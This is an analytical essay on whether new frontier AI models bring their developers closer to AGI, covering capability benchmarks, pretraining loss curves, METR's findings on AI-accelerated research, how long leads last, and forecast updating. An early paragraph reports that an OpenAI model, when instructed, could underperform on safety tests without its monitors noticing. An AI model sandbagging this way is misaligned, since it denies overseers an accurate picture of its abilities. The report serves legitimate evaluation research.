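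That evidence soon went out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, was rated below High for self-improvement, though both models were rated Critical in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only tighter security, so it may have mattered less to customers than the cybersecurity rating. The self-improvement rating is more relevant to AGI, because it removes one of the clearer reasons for thinking that OpenAI's best model falls short of it. But a model can be a useful assistant without being able to replace a researcher, and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

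A low rating is also evidence of limited ability only if the model did its best on the tests. When OpenAI instructed the first Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI didn't report that Astra had done this on its own during the safety tests. But a model with broad, human-level abilities would presumably be better at underperforming undetected, so low scores will become less reassuring as models improve.

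## Does training a more capable model bring its developer closer to AGI?

A company can claim that a new model brings it closer to AGI without claiming that the model is AGI. The strongest case for the claim that it is closer is that today's methods will eventually produce AGI if developers keep improving them, so a better model is progress toward it. The argument continues that the company can use the model to help build the next one, which speeds up later progress. Since the company has the model before anyone else does, it stays ahead and reaches AGI first.

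This argument has three premises:

1. Current methods lead to AGI.
2. Each model speeds up work on its successor.
3. The developer keeps the lead it gains.

Any of them could be false while the others are true. If current methods can't produce AGI, a company might lead the field for years without getting closer to it. If leads don't last, better models might bring AGI closer for everyone at about the same time.

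### Are current methods enough?

Developers pretrain a large neural network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks such as fixing a program. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the first stage matters most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, developers can expect a lot more progress from building better predictors.

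In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) for a report published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees. He argues that language models lack a proper model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Altman took a similar position when he told Forbes that AGI needed more breakthroughs.

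Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new idea. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, apparently on Epoch's scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On a benchmark with the slope of 0.1 used earlier, a 22-unit gain would raise a score from 25% to 75%. Someone who said in 2023 that bigger models wouldn't be enough could say this proved them right, because the gain required a new way of training. Someone who expected steady progress could reply that the same companies found the new method within a year or two through ordinary research.

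Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined around when these "reasoning" models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. That would fit the sceptics' worry that current methods mostly improve what developers train for.

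Events in 2026 have tested a few of the sceptics' predictions. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weakened the claim that today's models learn unfamiliar games too slowly. OpenAI's data also went against the prediction that pretraining had run out of room. But nobody has shown that a model can learn on the job for months as an employee does, and the year's best-known tests took place on computers, so they provide little evidence about LeCun's doubts concerning the physical world. The AAAI survey predates all of this evidence, and its respondents might answer differently now.

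Whether current methods lead to AGI therefore remains an open question. The case that they do is stronger than in 2025, mainly because two of the more specific objections have failed.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and then calculates

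loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Raising that chance to 60% would improve the loss to 0.51.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

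If a model typically gives the correct token a 50% probability, a 0.022 fall in loss would raise that to about 51%, and a 0.156 fall would raise it to about 58%. At these rates, loss fell more between February and November 2026 than in the four years before.

Raschka sees the data as confirmation that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau. That is right about 2026 but overstates pretraining's progress in the previous few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. People who said that pretraining had stalled were roughly right about OpenAI at the time, but wrong if they thought it had reached a permanent limit.

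The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI admits its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it wouldn't obviously explain a break in 2026.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasises. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. But loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, and capability indices don't show the same break in trend.

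METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use a long output. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token separately, whereas benchmarks usually let it work through a problem before it answers. Perhaps models improved until 2025 mainly by making better use of that extra text, and since then mainly by predicting better. An index could then rise steadily even though the source of the improvement had changed.

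AI does more and more of OpenAI's research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, suggests that loss may have fallen faster because OpenAI solved its pretraining problems. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the pretraining problems let OpenAI apply a backlog of human ideas and use computing power that it had been unable to use well. gw estimates that five or six months then passed before the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another large run.

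This explanation fits the timing well, and it makes the loss curve weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Lorica reports that Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If loss is still falling as quickly at the end of 2027, the backlog explanation will be much less convincing.

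### Do models help build their successors?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report for that model, that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

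The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives more of the report's figures. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. If writing code had been the main limit on research, such a large shift should have started to show in the index. There may be a delay, though, because models take many months to develop, so one released in October benefited only partly from September's tools.

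Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, attributes the interview to the Financial Times and notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

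Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Ideas for improving AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company needs increasing research effort to keep its old pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort without making progress faster. The October finding still deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while Kavukcuoglu didn't quantify his "major factor".

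The best evidence for a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (figures reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR also estimated that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

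Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In the earlier example of Anthropic's threshold, doubling the rate of progress raised a year's combined gain from 9-fold to 81-fold. Computing power still triples, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) instead of threefold. Researchers must therefore make three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

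They also need computing power to test their ideas, and they don't get any more of it. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Labour has to increase ninefold to triple the speed with the same computing power. Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

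The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed takes a little less than five times as much labour. Staff estimates also vary. In a July note, METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about fourfold in Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview and twofold in another source, and urges caution about both. In the Anthropic document, only 4 of 18 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness.

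The amount of code a developer produces is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

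The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page that dates from 2024. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If AI had added a second boost, one might expect the industry's speed to have doubled twice, but it hasn't.

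METR's researchers had access to data on Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning, so they could test this idea much better than someone with only public scores. Their judgement that AI was mostly responsible is decent evidence, but nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to dismiss while the data are secret. AI almost certainly helps to build its successors, but it is less certain that this help, rather than a one-off improvement in training, explains the doubling.

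A speed-up also doesn't have to keep growing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI provides more research labour, this labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first step look much stronger than expected and the others only a little stronger. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. But limited computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace.

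### How long does a lead last?

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so METR's figure doesn't show how fast Anthropic is moving compared with its rivals. If OpenAI also had a doubling in 2024, Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is much smaller than a factor of two.

Suppose two companies start at the same point, but one does research 1.3 times as fast as the other. After a year, the faster company has made as much progress as the slower one would make in 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 months, so it is 3.6 months ahead.

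Now suppose the rival can copy any advance within four months. At the end of the year, it can have everything the leader had after eight months, which is 8 × 1.3 = 10.4 months of progress. In the best case, it can add the last four months of its own work, which brings it to 14.4 months and reduces the lead to 1.2 months. In the worst case, the rival's own work only repeats what it copies. Copying then doesn't help in the first year, because the rival could make 12 months of progress by itself, but it keeps the lead from ever exceeding 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 months.

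| Leader's relative speed | Lead after a year without copying | Lead if the rival copies but its own work adds nothing | Lead if the rival copies and adds its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Copying within four months could erase most, but not all, of a 3.6-month lead. A leader that was three times as fast would stay well ahead even if others copied it.

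The history of the industry suggests that advantages of that size are rare or brief, and so far having the best model hasn't been enough to keep a company in front. Google developed much of the technology behind language models but still fell behind when the chatbot race began. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) recounts how Google got back to the front by some measures and then fell behind again. OpenAI took the lead with reasoning models, and Anthropic has since caught up.

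### Open-weight models and distillation

Another way to measure how long a lead lasts is to compare the best models overall with the best ones whose weights are published. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its index. A few months later, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The best open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind.

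Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure each with benchmarks from its own time. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues thought the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

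Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the comparison makes open models look somewhat closer to the leader than they are, because closed developers have usually released something better by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era. Catching up with a breakthrough in half the time suggests that companies are getting better at copying breakthroughs, but it doesn't necessarily halve the distance to the current leader.

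One way to copy a breakthrough is to distil a rival's model. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials reportedly said in its defence, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

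No public evidence settles how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. To measure its effect, someone would have to train the same Chinese model without answers from American models and compare the two versions. The result matters because leading companies can protect their lead by restricting access to their models if rivals are catching up mainly through distillation, but this won't help much if rivals are relying mainly on their own research.

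### Training a model and releasing it

A developer gets the research benefits of a new model as soon as its staff can use it, even before release. Releasing the model brings in money for the next training run. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August. Customers also find faults and uses that the developer missed. But release lets rivals study the model's answers and train on them.

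In the example above, suppose the leader keeps each advance to itself for six months, and the rival needs another four months to copy it. The delay is now ten months instead of four. If the rival can add its own work, the leader's advantage after a year is (1.3 − 1) × 10 = 3 months, compared with 1.2 months if it had released each advance immediately. The leader would have to weigh the longer lead against six months of lost sales.

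Some companies have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is further ahead than GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models at Anthropic raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and that the acceleration is much harder to see from public models alone. Someone who follows only product launches could therefore underestimate both the leaders and their lead over everyone else.

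Companies hold models back for reasons other than secrecy. In August 2026, Siegler described the frontier as under a caution flag because OpenAI and Anthropic had withheld or were withholding models after a series of security problems. Siegler also mentioned less noble possible reasons, such as high costs and a shortage of computing power.

Withholding a model doesn't keep its developer's knowledge entirely private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and Anthropic's redactions suggest it had a similar worry. A rival that knows only that a method works can stop spending money on the alternatives.

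### One company or the whole field?

The evidence is strongest for the premise that models help build their successors, at least in the sense of doing useful work. The evidence that this help has doubled the pace of progress is much weaker, because the best of it comes from one company's largely secret data, and Google DeepMind found no such effect in October. Whether current methods are enough for AGI is still uncertain. The premise that a developer keeps its lead has the least support, because the leading developer has changed several times and followers seem to be catching up faster.

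"Closer to AGI" therefore usually describes the whole field better than it describes one company. Rivals learn from a new model what is possible, and they can often match it within months. The leader is still closer to AGI than it was before, but it has less reason to think it will get there first. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, according to Siegler. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is easier for them to say than for most competitors.

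This could change if AI starts doing most AI research. According to the table, a company whose unreleased models made its research three times as fast as anyone else's would gain two years on its rivals in one year, if they couldn't copy it. It could then use that lead to build models that sped up its research further. Training the best model might then bring one company much closer to AGI than the others, and outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the company would have good reason not to release the model.

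## How much should a new frontier model change a forecast of AGI?

Forecasters already expect better models every few months, so a new model gives them reason to expect AGI sooner only if it is better than they expected by its release date. A model that only matches their expectations can still bring AGI closer, but their forecasts already account for that progress.

### Working out the change

Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive early, meaning before 2030, and a 70% chance that it will arrive later. Before the next big release, she writes down how likely she thinks various results are in each case. If AGI is coming early, she gives the new model an 80% chance of at least keeping up with the recent trend. If AGI is coming late, she gives it 60%. The model comes out, and at first she hears only that it kept up. By Bayes' rule, her new forecast of early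 AGI is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

She then learns that the model was far above the trend. She had given a jump like that a 30% chance if AGI is early but only 5% if it is late, so her forecast becomes

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.125 = 72%

The jump changes her forecast much more than keeping up would, because she thought a jump was six times as likely if AGI is early as if it isn't, and keeping up only a third more likely. Her estimates also determine how she should respond to the other possible results.

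| Result | Chance if AGI is early | Chance if AGI is late | Forecast of early AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the trend | 30% | 5% | 72% |
| On the trend, with no jump | 50% | 55% | 28% |
| Behind the trend | 20% | 40% | 18% |

A model exactly on the trend slightly lowers her forecast, because she had thought a jump was possible and it didn't happen. Her three possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely she thought each result was, average to the 30% she started with. This is true of any consistent forecaster, so someone who is sure the next release will raise their forecast should raise it now.

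Choosing the likelihoods is the hard part. If the forecaster had put the chance of a jump in a world where AGI is late at 15% instead of 5%, the same jump would raise her forecast to only 46%.

GPT-5's release made one forecaster expect AGI later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because developers were using far more reinforcement learning. This might have produced a model with an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 arrived that month without any very large jump. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, which was still a smaller increase than Greenblatt had thought possible. AGI before 2029 now seemed "substantially less likely", according to the essay's subtitle on the website of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

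### Which trend?

At least two trends plausibly fit METR's time horizon data. In its January 2026 update, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was about 131 days. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost sevenfold at the faster one.

Suppose the leading model has a five-hour horizon, and nine months later a new model reaches 20 hours. On the slower trend, the horizon would be about 13 hours by then, so the new model is almost four months early. On the faster trend, it would be about 21 hours, so the new model is on time. Two forecasters who accept the same measurement could therefore disagree about whether it should change their forecasts.

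New models often have no measurement on release day. METR warns that it may take some time to test a new model, or may not test it at all. The newest figures are also the least reliable, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to use for very recent models. GPT-5 scored 150, and about 15 months later Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174, a rate of roughly 19 points a year. The rate is imprecise because it depends on two models and each score is uncertain by a few points.

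There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. METR's assessment of Anthropic, discussed above, used the company's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

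If AGI were five years away at the old pace, it would be about 3.6 years away at 1.4 times that pace and about 2.6 years away at 1.9 times. For a forecast of when anyone will build AGI, 1.4 seems the safer starting point, though one company could get there first by moving faster than the rest.

### Was Astra a jump?

Whether Astra was ahead of the trend depends on the measure.

| Measure | Point of comparison | GPT-6 Astra | Reading |
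|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 | 62.7% | A large jump |
| Time horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes, forecast for 2028 | Probably 15–40 minutes | Years early |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 170, on a straight line from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 | 166 at launch, later revised to 169 | On the trend or slightly behind |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | No gain |

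The second row comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had expected the best models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra scored so close to the maximum on their tasks that they could only place its horizon between eight minutes and an hour. Even eight minutes is longer than they had forecast for 2028. But models can normally write out their reasoning, so a jump on this measure may not make them much more useful.

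Astra did improve in ways that the last row leaves out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra scored two points higher than Sol as a coding agent while using a third of the tokens. This efficiency is good for customers, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

With this many measures, a new model will often be far ahead on at least one. Suppose the imaginary forecaster follows ten unrelated measures, each with the same chance of a jump as before, 30% if AGI is early and 5% if it is late. The chance of at least one jump is then 97% if AGI is early and 40% if it is late. If she hears only that the model jumped on something, her forecast should rise from 30% to 51%, not to 72%. Real benchmarks overlap, so the correction would be smaller, but she should still decide before the release which measures matter most.

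After Astra's result, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said progress had been "twice as fast" as he had predicted and moved his forecast of AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The magazine, which relied on a report in The Decoder, does not give the new year he predicted, so it is hard to tell how far his forecast moved.

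Chollet had good reason to react strongly, because ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure the ability central to ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter should probably react less, since Astra's skill at unfamiliar games is weak evidence of whether it outperforms people at most paid work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, was also impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that it appeared to be a genuine advance, and he was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If those problems turn out to be minor, sceptics would have a better reason to expect AGI soon than another high score on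 a game would give them.

### The report that moved forecasts more than Astra did

One of the largest forecast revisions of the autumn followed METR's assessment of Anthropic rather than a model release. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

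On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That would be AGI by most definitions that leave out physical work. METR's report was the biggest of many influences on their forecasts.

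METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes to:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Even in Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecasting model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. A result that unlikely should change a forecast a lot, but it also suggests that something is wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

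Their new dates vary with the method. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they extended the trend in how much researchers say AI helps them, they got mid-2028. Cotra reacted even more strongly, calling METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculated that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

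Measuring the pace of research is a sensible way to forecast AGI, because a faster pace affects every later release, while a single release shows only the field's current state. But such a forecast depends heavily on a few numbers. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the choice of analysis.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved in both directions. btw.media reported that he had earlier pushed back his forecasts for fully autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to around 2034, because progress had been "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. Such reversals can be a sign of honesty, but they are also a reason for others not to copy each revision in full.

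### Reading a forecasting platform

A forecast that combines many people's predictions should be steadier than one from a small group, but its median date can be a poor guide to what a release has changed. In mid-2026, before Astra came out, Metaculus's median for its harder question about general AI was November 2030. That question includes a robotics task, so a forecaster could be astonished by Astra's results and still have good reason not to change the date.

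Median dates also tend to get later as time passes without AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year has a median of about six and a half years from now. If a year passes without AGI and they still think the chance is 10% a year, their median date moves a year later. A median date that doesn't move for a year can therefore mean that forecasters expect faster progress than they did before. The change in the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, is a clearer measure.

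### How earlier forecasts turned out

If forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, they should expect AGI sooner even before the next model comes out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. His own forecasts came from a March 2025 article and a forecasting panel he joined that August.

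| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
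| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, in a 2024 survey: about 2054 | Apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who had stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

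Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it will reach 32% three years later, but a forecast that adds two points a year will predict only 10%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

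These results are strong evidence that people underestimated progress on benchmarks. The main objection is that this doesn't show they are underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. Mathematics and programming are easy to grade, so developers can train models on them intensively, while long-term memory and good judgement in messy situations might improve much more slowly. Todd's results give this objection some support, because most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Those effects are closer to the charter's definition of AGI than a FrontierMath score is.

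The few broader predictions that people have checked mostly erred in the opposite direction from forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. This weakens the argument that the consistent error in those forecasts should count, even though it concerns only part of the question, because benchmarks and revenue are what people have been able to check so far. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026. Four had missed, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct one predicted a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *2025 in AI predictions* similarly marks as false a prediction that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months.

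These failures are weak evidence that AGI forecasts in general are too early. The Ledger deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. The forecasts that can be graded so far are also a biased sample. A forecast of AGI by 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of AGI in 2045 can't be proved too late until AGI arrives. Until then, every AGI forecast with a settled result will have been too early, even if most forecasters expect AGI much later than it will actually arrive.

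The errors in benchmark forecasts should probably move AGI forecasts earlier, but by a smaller proportion. Someone might expect AGI in ten years, with four years for models to master the kinds of task that benchmarks cover and six for everything else. If the first stage takes two years instead of four, AGI is eight years away. It is five years away only if the second stage also takes half as long, and Todd's results contain little evidence about that stage.

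Someone who has made this correction should also react less to the next impressive model. If they now expect progress to continue at the faster pace, a model that would have astonished them in 2025 may match their forecast.
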